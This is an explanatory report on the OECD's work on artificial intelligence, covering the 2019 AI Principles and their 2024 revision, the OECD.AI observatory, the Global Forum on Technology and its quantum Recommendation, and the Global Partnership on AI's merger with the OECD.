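# The OECD Global Forum on Technology and the OECD's Work on AI: the AI Principles, OECD.AI, the Global Partnership on AI and Hiroshima Reporting

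## The OECD's AI standard and observatory before the Forum, 2016–2022

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental organisation in Paris with 38 member countries, most of them wealthy. Governments use it to compare policies, gather statistics and agree common standards on subjects from tax to the environment. It began working on artificial intelligence (AI) in 2016. By 2022 it had produced the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the AI Principles, and a public website, OECD.AI, that tracks what governments do about the technology. In December 2022 it announced the OECD Global Forum on Technology (GFTech, or the Forum), a series of events and expert groups on emerging technologies in general. Others at the OECD were already responsible for its work on AI, and the Forum's name does not show whether it has much to do with that work.

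### How the OECD makes a standard

The Council governs the OECD. It has one representative for each member country and one for the European Union, and by the OECD's account it decides by consensus. Ministers meet once a year at the Ministerial Council Meeting, where major texts are usually adopted. More than 300 committees and other groups work under the Council, and national officials do most of the negotiating in them. The Secretariat, a permanent staff of more than 3,500 according to the OECD's *Organisational structure*, writes the analysis and organises the meetings. The main committee for AI is the Digital Policy Committee, which in these years was called the Committee on Digital Economy Policy. Outside experts worked out what the AI standard should contain, the committee's delegates turned that into a draft and approved it, and the Council adopted it.

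The OECD counts more than 500 legal instruments since its creation in 1961 and sorts them into five categories. Decisions bind every member that does not abstain. Recommendations, the category that includes the AI standard, have no legal force. A government that adheres to one makes a political commitment, and the others expect it to do its best to carry it out. In a 2020 printing of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the wording was slightly stronger. Adherents, the OECD's term for governments that sign up, would "do their utmost", and members that did not intend to comply usually abstained. Countries outside the OECD may also adhere. No court enforces a Recommendation, but its implementation is reviewed, and for AI the Council told the committee to report within five years on how governments were carrying out the text.

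OECD committees can invite countries that are not OECD members, which the OECD calls Partners, but only within limits. Under the lightest form of invitation, a Partner attends one meeting at a time, for the non-confidential items only, and the committee needs clearance from the Council first. The OECD describes a Global Forum as a network of policy makers and stakeholders that one or more committees create when they want to involve more countries and outside groups than their own meetings can take. All members may attend, as may countries with a standing place in the parent committee, and the Secretariat may invite others after sending the parent committee the list. Seventeen subjects have such a Forum under the ordinary rules, including agriculture, biotechnology, digital security, trade and now technology.

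Global Forums exist to spot emerging issues, bring views closer together and take OECD standards to countries that had no part in writing them. The OECD states in its directory of official groups that "Global Fora are not OECD bodies". A Forum may persuade a government, but it cannot adopt anything, and any Recommendation has to come through a committee and the Council.

### From a half-day event to a Recommendation

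The OECD's AI work began at a Technology Foresight Forum, an event separate from the later Global Forum on Technology. The OECD had held Technology Foresight Forums since 2005, and by the 2010s its digital committee was running one every two years, each on a technology that its delegates chose. According to the OECD's *Technology Foresight Forum 2016* (2016), earlier forums had covered cloud computing, big data and the Internet of things, and the delegates chose AI for the forum on 17 November 2016 with strong support from Japan's communications ministry.

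At the half-day meeting, researchers, officials and people from Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft spoke to the committee. Their worries included a few firms capturing most of the gains, job losses and algorithms that nobody can inspect. According to the OECD's *Summary of the CDEP Technology Foresight Forum* (2017), participants wanted people to be able to question the decisions AI makes about them, and some thought "explainability" a more useful aim than transparency, since machine-made code soon becomes too complex to read. Participants encouraged the OECD to write general guidelines, and some also suggested prohibiting certain applications, such as autonomous weapons.

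A conference followed in 2017, and in May 2018 the committee agreed to set up an expert group to scope principles, aiming for a Recommendation in 2019. The group, known as AIGO (a name the OECD later reused), had more than 50 members from governments, industry, trade unions, civil society and universities. Its chair was Wonki Min, a South Korean vice-minister who also chaired the committee, according to the OECD's list of participants. The experts met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, twice in Paris, once at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and once in Dubai. According to the OECD, they also reached a common understanding of what an "AI system" is and set out the stages of its life cycle. The committee approved a draft at a special meeting on 14–15 March 2019, and the Council adopted it at ministerial level on 22 May.

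Japan was already pressing the subject, and the G7's technology ministers had taken it up in April 2016, so that year's OECD event can't be called the cause of all this. But the sequence is a useful precedent for how a discussion at the OECD can contribute to a standard. The committee that held the event could also commission experts and draft a text.

Forty-two governments signed up to the AI Principles at once, comprising the 36 countries that then belonged to the OECD plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Agence Europe's *OECD adopts recommendation on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* (2019) noted that China and several EU members, such as Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus, had not signed up. The OECD now counts 47 Adherents.

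### What the 2019 text contains

The Recommendation has two halves. Five values-based principles apply to everyone with an active part in building or running AI, whom the drafters called "AI actors", and Adherents undertake to promote them. In the wording of 2019, since revised, they are:

1. Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: people should steer AI towards benefits for humanity and the planet, including less inequality and better protection of nature.
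2. Human-centred values and fairness: AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, and keep safeguards such as the capacity for a human to decide.
3. Transparency and explainability: people should know when they are dealing with AI, and those it harms should get enough information to challenge the outcome.
4. Robustness, security and safety: systems should work properly throughout their lives, even under foreseeable misuse, and AI actors should keep decisions traceable and manage risks.
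5. Accountability: AI actors should answer for the proper functioning of their systems and for respecting the other four principles.

The other half consists of five recommendations to governments:

1. Investing in AI research and development: put public money into research and open datasets, and encourage private money to follow.
2. Fostering a digital ecosystem for AI: build up the infrastructure AI needs and safe ways of sharing data.
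3. Shaping an enabling policy environment for AI: allow controlled trials of new systems and adapt existing rules to them.
4. Building human capacity and preparing for labour market transformation: teach people to use AI and support workers whose jobs it displaces.
5. International co-operation for trustworthy AI: share knowledge, and develop common technical standards and comparable measurements.

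The drafters qualified much of the text. In four of the five principles, the duty depends on the context and on the "state of art", and on investment, governments need only "consider" spending. The text sets no thresholds and forbids no use of AI, although some participants had suggested prohibitions in 2016. It would be hard to show that a government had breached it, which probably helped 42 governments to sign at once.

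The G20, the group of large economies that includes China, India and Russia, took up the OECD's AI Principles within three weeks of their adoption. Its trade and digital ministers met in Tsukuba, Japan, on 8 and 9 June 2019 and attached a set of non-binding "G20 AI Principles" to their statement (G20, 2019). They copied the OECD's five principles and five recommendations to governments almost word for word and acknowledged the source, but left out the OECD's definitions and monitoring arrangements. The G20 "supports" the principles but only "takes note of" the recommendations, a distinction that later summaries often omit. China's government has therefore endorsed the values but not the policy programme, and it does not have to report to the OECD on either. G20 leaders welcomed the principles at their Osaka summit later in June.

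### OECD.AI and the people around it

In the Recommendation, the Council also gave the digital committee several tasks, including to "provide a forum for exchanging information on AI policy and activities". According to its notes to the current edition, the OECD responded by setting up the AI Policy Observatory, OECD.AI, and an informal Network of Experts on AI, both of which started in February 2020. The Global Forum on Technology, which is unrelated to this task, was created almost three years later.

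The core of OECD.AI is a database of national AI policies, which the OECD built with the European Commission. Governments and other contributors update it themselves. It held material on around 60 countries in mid-2020, and the OECD has since put the figure at almost 70. At the launch, Makiko Yamada, a Japanese vice-minister, argued that the database was useful because officials debating a policy at home need to be able to cite what other countries do. Because the countries supply the entries, the database is better evidence of what they have announced than of what they have carried out. The site also shows live data on AI trends, much of it from partners, which at the launch included Microsoft, LinkedIn and the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia.

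Two of the better-known tools came later and do not appear in the OECD's launch leaflet. The AI Incidents Monitor gathers incidents and hazards "as they appear in the global press", according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*. It therefore misses harms that the press does not report. The Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for AI collects methods that developers and others can use to make systems trustworthy, practical guidance that the principles lack.

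In July 2019, the committee decided to create the expert network. It first met on 26 February 2020, the day before OECD.AI went live, with representatives from 30 countries and the European Commission (OECD, 2020). It later grew to more than 250 experts, by the OECD's count. Governments, business, trade unions, civil society and the internet's technical community nominate the members. They work unpaid and mostly by video call, in groups that meet every six to eight weeks. The groups are advisory. Under their terms of reference, they are not official bodies and cannot issue guidance on the OECD's behalf (OECD, 2024).

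One group gained official standing in early 2022, when the committee turned the experts on national AI policies into the Working Party on AI Governance (AIGO). Its members are mainly the national officials responsible for AI policy, and they direct the committee's whole AI programme, including the data work on OECD.AI. According to the OECD's *About AIGO*, their remit includes foresight "on AI and on related emerging technologies". The Forum also covers emerging technologies, so the two bodies' formal remits overlap.

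Fourteen countries and the European Union launched the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) outside the OECD's own committees on 15 June 2020 to bring experts together on research and practical projects. Their *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) tied GPAI's aims to the values in the OECD Recommendation. GPAI was to have its own council and steering committee, but the OECD (2020) agreed to house its secretariat under an arrangement that also gave the OECD a permanent observer's seat.

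### Four kinds of link

Bodies that work on related subjects can be linked by shared texts, shared staff, a division of subjects between them or formal decisions. These links vary considerably in strength.

A shared text is the easiest link to make. Anyone can cite the AI Principles without asking, and the G20 ministers decided for themselves how much of them to use. Shared staff are a closer tie, because people carry knowledge and contacts with them. Karine Perset was a contact for the 2016 foresight forum and by 2020 was administrator of OECD.AI. Andrew Wyckoff, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, gave the welcome at the forum and introduced OECD.AI. Still, one directorate can run several projects that have little to do with each other, so shared staff are a reason to look for a connection but little evidence of one.

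At the launch of OECD.AI, Sasha Rubel of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, described a division of subjects between the two organisations. The OECD would give policy advice on economic and technical questions, while UNESCO would work in depth on its own fields and bring in the concerns of poorer countries. Such a division is hard to see because it consists largely of what each organisation leaves alone, and it can last for years with few joint documents.

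Formal decisions are recorded and dated. The Council instructed the digital committee to follow up on the Recommendation, and the committee created the expert network and then the working party. Of the four, only formal decisions can give one body authority over another's work.

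## The Global Forum on Technology and the place of AI in it, 2022–2026

The OECD announced the Forum in December 2022, at a meeting of digital ministers in Gran Canaria, Spain. ChatGPT had been public for two weeks and the ministers had a session on the AI Principles, but the Forum's founding text does not mention AI. In it, the OECD gave the Forum five tasks:

1. Encourage international dialogue, backed by evidence, on the technologies at the front of policy debate, partly to inform principles that rest on shared values.
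2. Pick out and analyse particular technologies "where there are gaps in existing fora", including their likely effects on society, the economy, security and sustainability.
3. Explore new ways of making policy for emerging technologies, such as regulation that adapts quickly.
4. Share good practice in governing technology, so that countries trust one another and settle on common approaches.
5. Strengthen the OECD's leadership in technology policy and bring its work to a wider audience.

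The OECD named quantum computing, semiconductors and synthetic biology (the design and construction of new biological parts and organisms) as examples for the second task. It also included "nexus technologies" and those on which other technologies depend. AI would fit that last description well, but the OECD already covered AI extensively, so a forum meant to look for gaps had little reason to begin there.

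The OECD took a different approach in *Harnessing the power of AI and emerging technologies* (2022), a short brief for the same ministers. It treated AI and the newer technologies together because they all depend on machine learning models, data, fast connections and computing power. It also called the lessons of its work on trustworthy AI "a foundational reference point" for policy on immersive environments, which mix physical and virtual surroundings. In the longer background paper of the same title, the OECD likewise wanted countries to build a common understanding of "AI and emerging technologies".

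The brief refers ministers to OECD.AI for evidence and does not mention the Forum. The two approaches can still be reconciled, because AI already had its principles and could serve as the worked example while the Forum focused on technologies that had none.

### Money, subjects and experts

By June 2023 the UK had committed £2 million to the Forum for events and analysis, and the United States and Spain were also contributing, according to the UK government's *UK chairs international emerging technologies development talks* (2023). The UK government named AI and engineering biology as subjects of the first event, and it wanted ministers to discuss AI's role in other fields, such as immersive technologies.

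*Global Forum on Technology Summary of the inaugural event*, by two members of the Forum's secretariat (Froissart and Kreiling, 2023), explains that national delegations to the OECD propose the Forum's events and the Secretariat organises them with the host. The programme therefore depends partly on what governments offer to support. The UK sponsored the first event, for instance, and Spain hosted one on quantum technologies in 2025. A delegation could have proposed an event on AI in the same way.

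The OECD settled on three focus technologies: immersive technologies, quantum technologies and synthetic biology. Immersive technologies include virtual reality and augmented reality, which adds digital images to a person's view of the real world. The OECD did not include semiconductors, one of the examples from 2022.

The Forum set up a group of experts for each focus technology. The immersive group had 41 members from 19 countries in April 2024 (OECD, *Immersive Technologies Briefing Document*, 2024), and the quantum group had about 50 from 25 countries (OECD, *Quantum Technologies Briefing Document*, 2024). Both groups listed "convergence with artificial intelligence and other digital technologies" among the opportunities to study. This gave AI a regular place in the Forum, but as part of the study of other technologies.

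### How AI came up, event by event

The inaugural event took place on 6 June 2023 at the OECD's headquarters in Paris, with over 300 participants from more than 50 countries. In a breakout session on responsible technology, speakers wanted research findings to reach policy makers through clearly stated principles. Froissart and Kreiling's 19-page summary records the OECD Recommendation on AI as the example. The mention is only a few words long, but it matches the 2022 brief, which treated AI as the field where the OECD had already shown how to do this.

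Generative AI came up in both of the day's sessions on particular technologies. Drew Endy of Stanford University, the keynote speaker on synthetic biology, contrasted it with his own field, which he said was less well known but might turn out to be the "real" general-purpose technology. In the session on immersive technologies, a speaker warned that a headset can put its wearer at the centre of a vivid story, and that generative AI could soon turn such stories into very persuasive disinformation. This warning is more useful for policy than Endy's remark because it concerns a risk that neither technology would pose to the same degree alone.

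The Forum's next large event, in November 2023, was about quantum technologies. In April 2024 it held a day on synthetic biology in Paris, just before a meeting of science ministers. The OECD's description of the day listed food security and soil health, health innovation, sustainable production and international co-operation as the themes, and gene editing, gene drives and biomanufacturing among the techniques. It did not mention AI, which is surprising because researchers were by then using AI to design proteins, though speakers may have raised it anyway.

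According to the OECD (2024), the science ministers welcomed a Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies at their meeting. It is meant to help governments prepare for a technology before its effects are clear. It contains six foundational values: human rights, safety and security, privacy, democratic values, sustainable development, and equity and inclusion. Another six concern how people develop and run a technology, and include transparency, responsibility and "technology stewardship", the duty of people with expertise to use it for the public good. Much of this overlaps with the AI Principles, but the Framework applies to any emerging technology. The Forum went on to use it, and could do so without adapting a text about AI.

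AI was most prominent at the Forum's event of 19–20 September 2024. The draft agenda, *The human future* (2024), described mass-market AI tools as a significant force behind a new wave of change. To make the case for the Framework, the subject of one session, the organisers wrote that generative AI "took many by surprise", which showed why governments need to anticipate new technologies. They also listed AI with 6G networks, autonomous vehicles and digital twins (virtual copies of real objects or places) as technologies they expected to converge. However, AI had no session of its own, and the event focused on health, learning and digitally augmented spaces as its high-impact areas.

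### What convergence adds: the example of remote surgery

AI's convergence with other technologies is the strongest reason for the Forum to deal with it. The OECD warns that, without safeguards, combinations of AI with immersive technology, neurotechnology, synthetic biology or quantum technologies "could inherit and widen the risks". It names the Forum as a place where countries can work together on these risks.

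In the September 2024 agenda, the OECD wrote that surgeons were already performing complex procedures with "AI-assisted telemedicine and augmented reality". The organisers gave no details. In a hypothetical case, a surgeon in a small hospital wears a headset, and software analyses the patient's scans and the camera picture to draw the edge of a tumour onto the surgeon's view of the body. A specialist in another city watches the same picture and gives advice.

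The AI Principles already cover much of the risk here. The patient should know that an AI system is involved and, if it harms them, should get enough information to challenge the outcome. The software should work reliably, and its makers should be able to trace how it drew the line. It should not serve some groups of patients worse than others. The surgeon must be able to overrule it, and somebody must be accountable for whether it works properly.

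The headset and the connection raise further questions about bystanders' privacy and timing. In *10 steps for policymakers to advance immersive technologies* (2025), the OECD points out that augmented reality captures data from the physical world around the user, which in a hospital includes data about nurses, visitors and other patients. The AI Principles call for respect for privacy, but they were not written with head-mounted cameras in mind. The patient could also be harmed even when the software finds the tumour's edge correctly, because the headset may show it half a second late or a few millimetres out of place.

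That makes it harder to say who is responsible. The AI Principles place duties on AI actors, and the headset maker or network operator may not count as one. Each company might be able to show that its own part worked. The hospital may also find it hard to change suppliers because, as the OECD notes, users often can't move their digital assets from one immersive platform to another.

The most serious problem is probably that the display can impair the surgeon's judgement. Surgeons can more easily mistake the software's line for something they have seen themselves when it seems to lie on the tissue than when it appears on a separate screen. They can still overrule the software, as the AI Principles require, but are less likely to notice when they should. The combination therefore weakens a safeguard that the rules for AI rely on, and a review of the software alone could miss this.

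The Forum's experts later studied part of this. The OECD's *An immersive technologies policy primer* covers remote health care, along with data collection and emerging cyber threats.

### Shared staff and a shared division

Elizabeth Thomas-Raynaud, who set up the Forum, joined the OECD in August 2020 to head the secretariat of the newly launched GPAI, according to her OECD biography. In April 2023 the organisation asked her to establish and lead the Forum, which held its first event two months later.

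The Forum and the AI work also had the same management. A biography of Karine Perset on the website of the AI Standards Hub, a British initiative, describes her as acting head of the OECD's AI and Emerging Digital Technologies Division, overseeing OECD.AI, GPAI and the "OECD Global Forum on Emerging Technologies". The OECD was still calling the Forum the Global Forum on Technology in June 2026, so the biography most likely mixes up its name with the division's.

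Perset and Audrey Plonk, a deputy director, reviewed the Forum's later papers. Barreneche, Benallaoua and Valenzuela thank them in a December 2025 paper on national quantum strategies, and Logan thanks them in a similar paper on immersive technologies. The draft programme for an AI event in June 2026 also listed Plonk as presenting the revised framework for company reporting under the G7's Hiroshima AI Process.

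So the people responsible for the OECD's AI work knew what the Forum was doing and commented on it, but they didn't necessarily choose its subjects. Delegations propose the events, and both papers also drew on the focus groups and on information from committee delegates. Not all of the Forum's work belongs to the AI division. Thomas-Raynaud's biography mentions teams across the directorate's divisions, and the head of a separate Responsible Innovation Unit was to chair the session on the Framework in September 2024.

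### From a focus group to a quantum standard

The Forum has made the most progress on quantum technologies, which use the behaviour of matter at the atomic scale to measure, compute and communicate. The Digital Policy Committee, which also prepares the AI Recommendation, requested the work in co-ordination with the OECD's science committee. According to the OECD's *A quantum technologies policy primer* (2025), the Forum began with an event for 340 participants in November 2023 and convened its focus group the next month. Over ten months, forty experts helped gather evidence and good practice, and they did not have to reach a consensus.

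The primer shows why governments might want a common text. A powerful enough quantum computer could break the encryption that protects most digital communication, including messages intercepted and stored today. In response, France, Spain, the Netherlands, the UK and the United States have banned exports of quantum computers with 34 or more qubits, the basic units of quantum computing, if their error rates are low enough. The Forum's experts worried that such controls would deter investors and make research posts harder to create. Yet no country has all the skills and parts it needs, so countries have to co-operate despite the security risks.

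The primer said the OECD "could develop a Council Recommendation" on quantum technologies, to build trust by setting out shared values. It took these values from the Framework of April 2024 and discussed each in turn. On privacy, for example, it said that new forms of encryption could protect personal data, while quantum sensors that see through materials could make surveillance more intrusive.

The Digital Policy Committee approved the primer on 20 January 2025. On 24 April the Forum brought over 200 people from 30 countries to Madrid, where Spain launched a national quantum strategy worth more than €800 million. By then the OECD was developing policy recommendations on responsible quantum technologies (OECD, *Entangled future*, 2025). The Council adopted the Recommendation on 28 May 2026 (Kop, *Why Quantum Governance Needs More Than a Common Vision at Évian*, 2026), and ministers welcomed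 it at their yearly meeting on 3–4 June (OECD, 2026).

AI had taken a similar route several years earlier:

| | AI | Quantum technologies |
|---|---|---|
| First event | Technology Foresight Forum, November 2016 | Global Forum on Technology, November 2023 |
| Experts | More than 50, meeting from September 2018 to February 2019 | 40 contributors over ten months, from December 2023 |
| Their task | Scope principles for a Recommendation | Gather evidence and good practice, without seeking consensus |
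| Council adoption | 22 May 2019 | 28 May 2026 |
| Time from first event to adoption | 30 months | 30 months |

The AI and quantum standards took the same total time, but that time was divided differently. With AI, a year and a half passed before the committee agreed to set up an expert group, and the standard followed within about twelve months. The quantum experts started almost at once, but the standard came sixteen months after their primer. The AI experts also contributed more directly to their standard. The Forum's group helped make the case for having a quantum standard, but it is less clear how much of the wording came from the group.

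Business at OECD, which represents companies in the organisation's work, writes in *OECD landmark recommendation on quantum technologies* that the Forum's analysis helped lay the groundwork for the recommendation. It also warns that export controls and research restrictions could still divide countries. Mauritz Kop, a technology lawyer, considers the recommendation's principles sound but familiar. He argues that governments now need deadlines and someone to report to, which voluntary co-ordination tends to deliver "slowly, unevenly or never". Kop has a stake in calling the principles familiar, because he believes that principles he helped write earlier influenced the OECD. His complaint about implementation is still fair, and it would apply to the AI Principles too.

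### No programme on AI in 2025 and 2026

The Forum appears to have held no event and published no paper centred on AI in 2025 or 2026. It worked instead on quantum and immersive technologies. In February 2026 it published a study of 53 policies on immersive technologies from 23 countries and the European Union, which found policy making fragmented and still at an early stage. The results were discussed in a webinar, according to the OECD's *Immersive technologies use cases and policy approaches* (2026).

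The quantum primer has the Forum's most detailed treatment of AI in this period, about a page and a half. The experts note that AI is already helping quantum technologies by cleaning up sensor readings and correcting errors in quantum computers. They thought quantum computing was much further from helping AI. They did not expect machine learning on quantum computers to be viable within ten years, partly because it is slow to move large sets of ordinary data into a quantum machine and get the results out.

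The OECD returned to the subject in 2026 with a three-part series on the blog of its AI observatory, OECD.AI, rather than through the Forum. The last part, *How quantum technologies could open new frontiers for AI*, came out in July and describes much the same obstacles. Katsuyuki Hanai, who wrote it with one co-author, had been a member of the Forum's quantum focus group, so the Forum's expertise had reached the observatory.

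The ministerial meeting of June 2026 shows the same separation. The Forum's side event was about quantum technologies, with support from Finland, Japan, Korea and the UK, according to the OECD's *International co-operation for the second quantum revolution* (2026). AI had its own side event on 2 June, supported by Costa Rica, Japan and the UK. Its programme, in the OECD's *Advancing International Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), covers the Hiroshima reporting framework and a policy toolkit from the OECD and GPAI. The programme lists Sara Rendtorff-Smith, by then head of the AI and Emerging Digital Technologies Division, as a speaker and does not mention the Forum.

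## The revised AI Principles and the merger with the Global Partnership on AI, 2023–2026

The OECD and GPAI, which began outside the OECD's committees, jointly produced the policy toolkit on the programme of that June 2026 side event. In November 2023 the OECD Council changed the definition of an AI system in its Recommendation. Ministers revised the AI Principles in May 2024, and GPAI merged with the OECD's AI programme that July.

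### A new definition of an AI system

The definition of 2019 suited systems that sort, score or forecast. It fitted generative AI less well, because such systems produce text, images and other content. The Council adopted a new definition on 8 November 2023:

| | 2019 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Human-defined | Explicit or implicit |
| How the system works | Not described | It infers from its input how to generate outputs |
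| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations or decisions | Outputs "such as" predictions, content, recommendations or decisions |
| What it can influence | Real or virtual environments | Physical or virtual environments |
| How systems differ | In autonomy | In autonomy, and in adaptiveness after deployment |

Under the old wording, a company could have argued that an essay or a picture is not a prediction, a recommendation or a decision. The new wording adds "content" to the list, and "such as" leaves room for outputs not yet thought of. The change to objectives closes a similar gap, because much of a language model's behaviour comes from the huge amounts of text it is trained on rather than from any goal its developers wrote down.

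These details matter more in a law than in a Recommendation, because a company whose product falls outside a law's definition has no duties under it. In its report to the Council, the OECD (2024) noted that the new definition had gone into the EU's AI Act, which binds companies, and the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty that binds the states that join it. The EU was still finishing the Act in late 2023, which is probably why the OECD revised the definition then instead of waiting for the full review six months later, although the OECD itself cited only a "window of opportunity".

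With a shared definition, companies also do not have to work out in each jurisdiction whether their product counts as AI, though their duties may still differ considerably between jurisdictions.

### What ministers changed in May 2024

The Digital Policy Committee prepared its five-year report to the Council through its working party, AIGO, which sent its delegates a questionnaire in December 2023. The delegates found the AI Principles fit for purpose overall but in need of updating, mainly because of generative AI. Ministers adopted the changes on 3 May 2024.

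The Forum has no recorded role in either revision. In the background note to the Recommendation, the OECD credits the committee and AIGO. It mentions the separate Technology Foresight Forum of 2016 but not the Global Forum on Technology.

The most significant addition is a safety provision that mechanisms should exist, "as appropriate", to override, repair or safely decommission an AI system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. The OECD linked this proposal to discussions about humans losing control of AI, a main topic at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The wording ministers adopted does not mention loss of control, so a government can read it as a rule about any faulty product, which may have made it easier to accept. It also does not specify who should provide the mechanisms.

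Under the revised Principles, AI actors should address misinformation and disinformation that AI amplifies, and mechanisms should exist "where technically feasible" to strengthen information integrity, meaning people's access to accurate and varied sources. Ministers added to both provisions that freedom of expression must be respected. Addressing misinformation can conflict with respecting free expression, for example when a company decides whether to label or remove a political video, and the Recommendation leaves that choice to others. Ministers also extended the human rights safeguards to cover deliberate misuse, accidental misuse and uses that a system's makers did not intend.

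The changes on transparency are harder to judge because they extend a somewhat weaker promise to more people. AI actors should now explain what their systems can and cannot do, and describe the data behind an output as well as the factors and logic. Under the 2019 text, people harmed by a system were to get plain information on the factors and logic so that they could challenge the outcome. Since 2024, everyone affected should get this information, but only "where feasible and useful". People who are harmed should still get enough information to challenge the outcome, but the text no longer specifies what that includes.

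The committee moved the duties to keep systems traceable and manage risks from the safety principle to the accountability principle, because they apply to all five principles. Ministers added responsible business conduct, the OECD's term for companies dealing with the harm their business may cause. Under the revised principle, AI actors should co-operate with their suppliers and users on risks, which now include violations of labour and intellectual property rights. The OECD gave hardware providers, investors and rights holders as examples of others who might be involved. In the remote surgery example, the software company would have more reason to work with the headset maker on a delayed display, but the headset maker would not necessarily have new duties.

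The drafters gave the environment less attention. They added "environmental sustainability" to the first principle, which already mentioned protecting nature, and asked governments to foster a "sustainable" digital ecosystem. In its report, the OECD interpreted the principle as support for energy-efficient AI, but ministers set no target and did not ask companies to disclose their energy use.

Governments should also co-operate "within and across jurisdictions" to make their AI rules interoperable. The OECD means that the rules may differ, but a company should be able to follow one country's without breaking another's. The OECD added this in response to the growing number of national AI policies, and it suits the organisation because its members regulate AI in very different ways. Some smaller additions concern open-source tools, open science and social protection for workers who lose their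 jobs.

### Who has signed up

By December 2023 the Recommendation had 46 Adherents: the 38 OECD members plus Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. The OECD counted 47 in 2024 by including the European Union. The number has probably risen since, because Saudi Arabia joined GPAI in February 2026 and new GPAI members must adhere to the Recommendation.

### Why GPAI joined the OECD

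The move to merge GPAI with the OECD began because the OECD's agreement with Canada and France to host GPAI's secretariat was due to end in December 2023. GPAI's members tried and failed to negotiate a new agreement that year, so they extended the old one to 30 June 2024 to give themselves time to decide what to do.

A working group put two options to GPAI's Executive Council on 7 March. GPAI could keep its structure and move its secretariat out of the OECD, or form a new partnership with the OECD and keep its name. The Executive Council chose the partnership. In its concept note, GPAI (2024) expected the merger to reduce costs and duplication by combining two secretariats with overlapping work. A member that did not already pay into the OECD's core budget would contribute €20,000 a year instead of €54,000.

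GPAI's secretariat wrote the note at the members' request. It was already based at the OECD, so it had an interest in the outcome. But the members also had practical reasons to stay, because if they moved they would have had to find a new host, staff and money in under four months. The Executive Council approved the final version on 26 June and gave ministers only until 28 June to comment, treating silence as consent. The partnership began in New Delhi in July.

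### How the merged partnership works

The integrated partnership has three governing bodies, and beneath them is a community of experts:

- The Council brings ministers together, normally once a year, to set the general direction. It can adopt a declaration. It is separate from the OECD Council, which adopts Recommendations.
- The Plenary meets at least twice a year and does most of the governing. Its members decide by consensus on the work programme, new members and publications.
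- The Steering Group was expected to meet about once a month to prepare the Plenary's decisions, and has no power to decide anything itself. Business, trade unions, civil society and technical experts sit on it alongside governments.
- The expert community combines GPAI's experts with the OECD's own AI network. It now has more than 500 members, according to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*.

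For a report, the Secretariat writes an outline with the experts and takes it to the Steering Group and then the Plenary. It then drafts the full text, which the Plenary must approve before it can carry the GPAI and OECD logos. Experts may also run projects outside the programme under a related brand, without money from the partnership's budget. Members then have three weeks to comment. GPAI's three expert centres, in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo, can use this route for practical projects that might otherwise wait months for a Plenary.

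All GPAI members are supposed to take part on an "equal footing", whether or not they belong to the OECD. This is a gain for India, which co-chaired the Plenary in 2024 and has no seat on the OECD Council. But the partnership operates under OECD rules, and its budget is part of the OECD's. The concept note also gives the Plenary no power to adopt or amend a Recommendation, so India can help decide what GPAI publishes about the AI Principles, but only the OECD Council can change them.

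### The Principles as a condition of entry

In 2020, GPAI's founders tied its aims to the values in the OECD Recommendation. The merger made adherence to the Recommendation a condition for any country that wants to join. An applicant must also show that it actively promotes responsible AI "grounded in human rights", be able to nominate competent experts and pay the €20,000 a year. The existing members must then agree by consensus.

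New members of GPAI must adhere to the Recommendation, but founding members of the new partnership could instead accept principles copied word for word from it into GPAI's terms of reference. All of them had done one or the other. India, Senegal and Serbia were not among the Adherents in December 2023, so they seem to have joined by accepting the copied principles. Adherence alone does not confer membership, since Egypt, Peru, Romania and Ukraine had adhered but are not members of GPAI.

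The partnership started with 44 countries: the 38 OECD members and Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Malta and Saudi Arabia brought the number to 46 in February 2026, and the European Union also takes part. Saudi Arabia's admission raises some doubt about how strictly members apply the conditions, because it is an absolute monarchy and the second of the AI Principles calls for respect for human rights and democratic values. Members may have given more weight to its AI policy than to its political system, or valued a wider membership enough to be flexible.

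### GPAI and the Forum compared

The Forum does not appear in the concept note, even among the possible observers. UNESCO does, as do the OECD's AI working party and its expert network. GPAI and the Forum share managers but are organised very differently:

| | GPAI since July 2024 | The Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | 46 countries and the European Union, which admit new members by consensus | No members of its own; OECD countries may attend, and others come by invitation |
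| Who decides | The Plenary, by consensus | OECD delegations propose events, and the Digital Policy Committee can request and approve studies |
| What it can publish | Reports, guidance and frameworks that the Plenary approves, and declarations by ministers | Event summaries, and studies that may need a committee's approval |

GPAI is formally much stronger than the Global Forum on Technology, since it has ministers, a work programme and control over its own publications. The Forum lacks such powers, but its quantum work led to a new Recommendation because the Digital Policy Committee had asked for the work and could take it further.

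### GPAI's priorities in 2026

GPAI's ministers met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, alongside India's AI Impact Summit. Josephine Teo of Singapore and Bae Kyunghoon of Korea chaired the meeting. In their summary, GPAI (2026) listed six priorities:

1. Collect more evidence, including live data on computing capacity and investment in AI.
2. Make the Hiroshima reporting framework easier to use and get more organisations to take part.
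3. Continue to study new developments, including agentic AI, which carries out tasks with little supervision.
4. Add open-source tools to the OECD's catalogue of methods for trustworthy AI.
5. Develop a policy toolkit together with countries outside GPAI.
6. Examine how AI is changing agriculture and other important sectors.

Most of the six continue or extend projects on OECD.AI, so GPAI's ministers now help set priorities for a site the OECD created for its own Recommendation. None of them covers AI's convergence with quantum, immersive or biological technologies, where the Forum would have the most to offer.

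### Measuring progress with the OECD.AI Index

On 19 February, the day before the ministers met, the OECD released the OECD.AI Index, a new measure of how countries carry out the Recommendation. The index has five components, one for each of the recommendations to governments, from investment in research to international co-operation. According to its technical paper (OECD, 2026), it combines 28 indicators specific to AI. The Secretariat fills gaps in the data with estimates, converts the indicators to a common scale, then weights them and adds them up.

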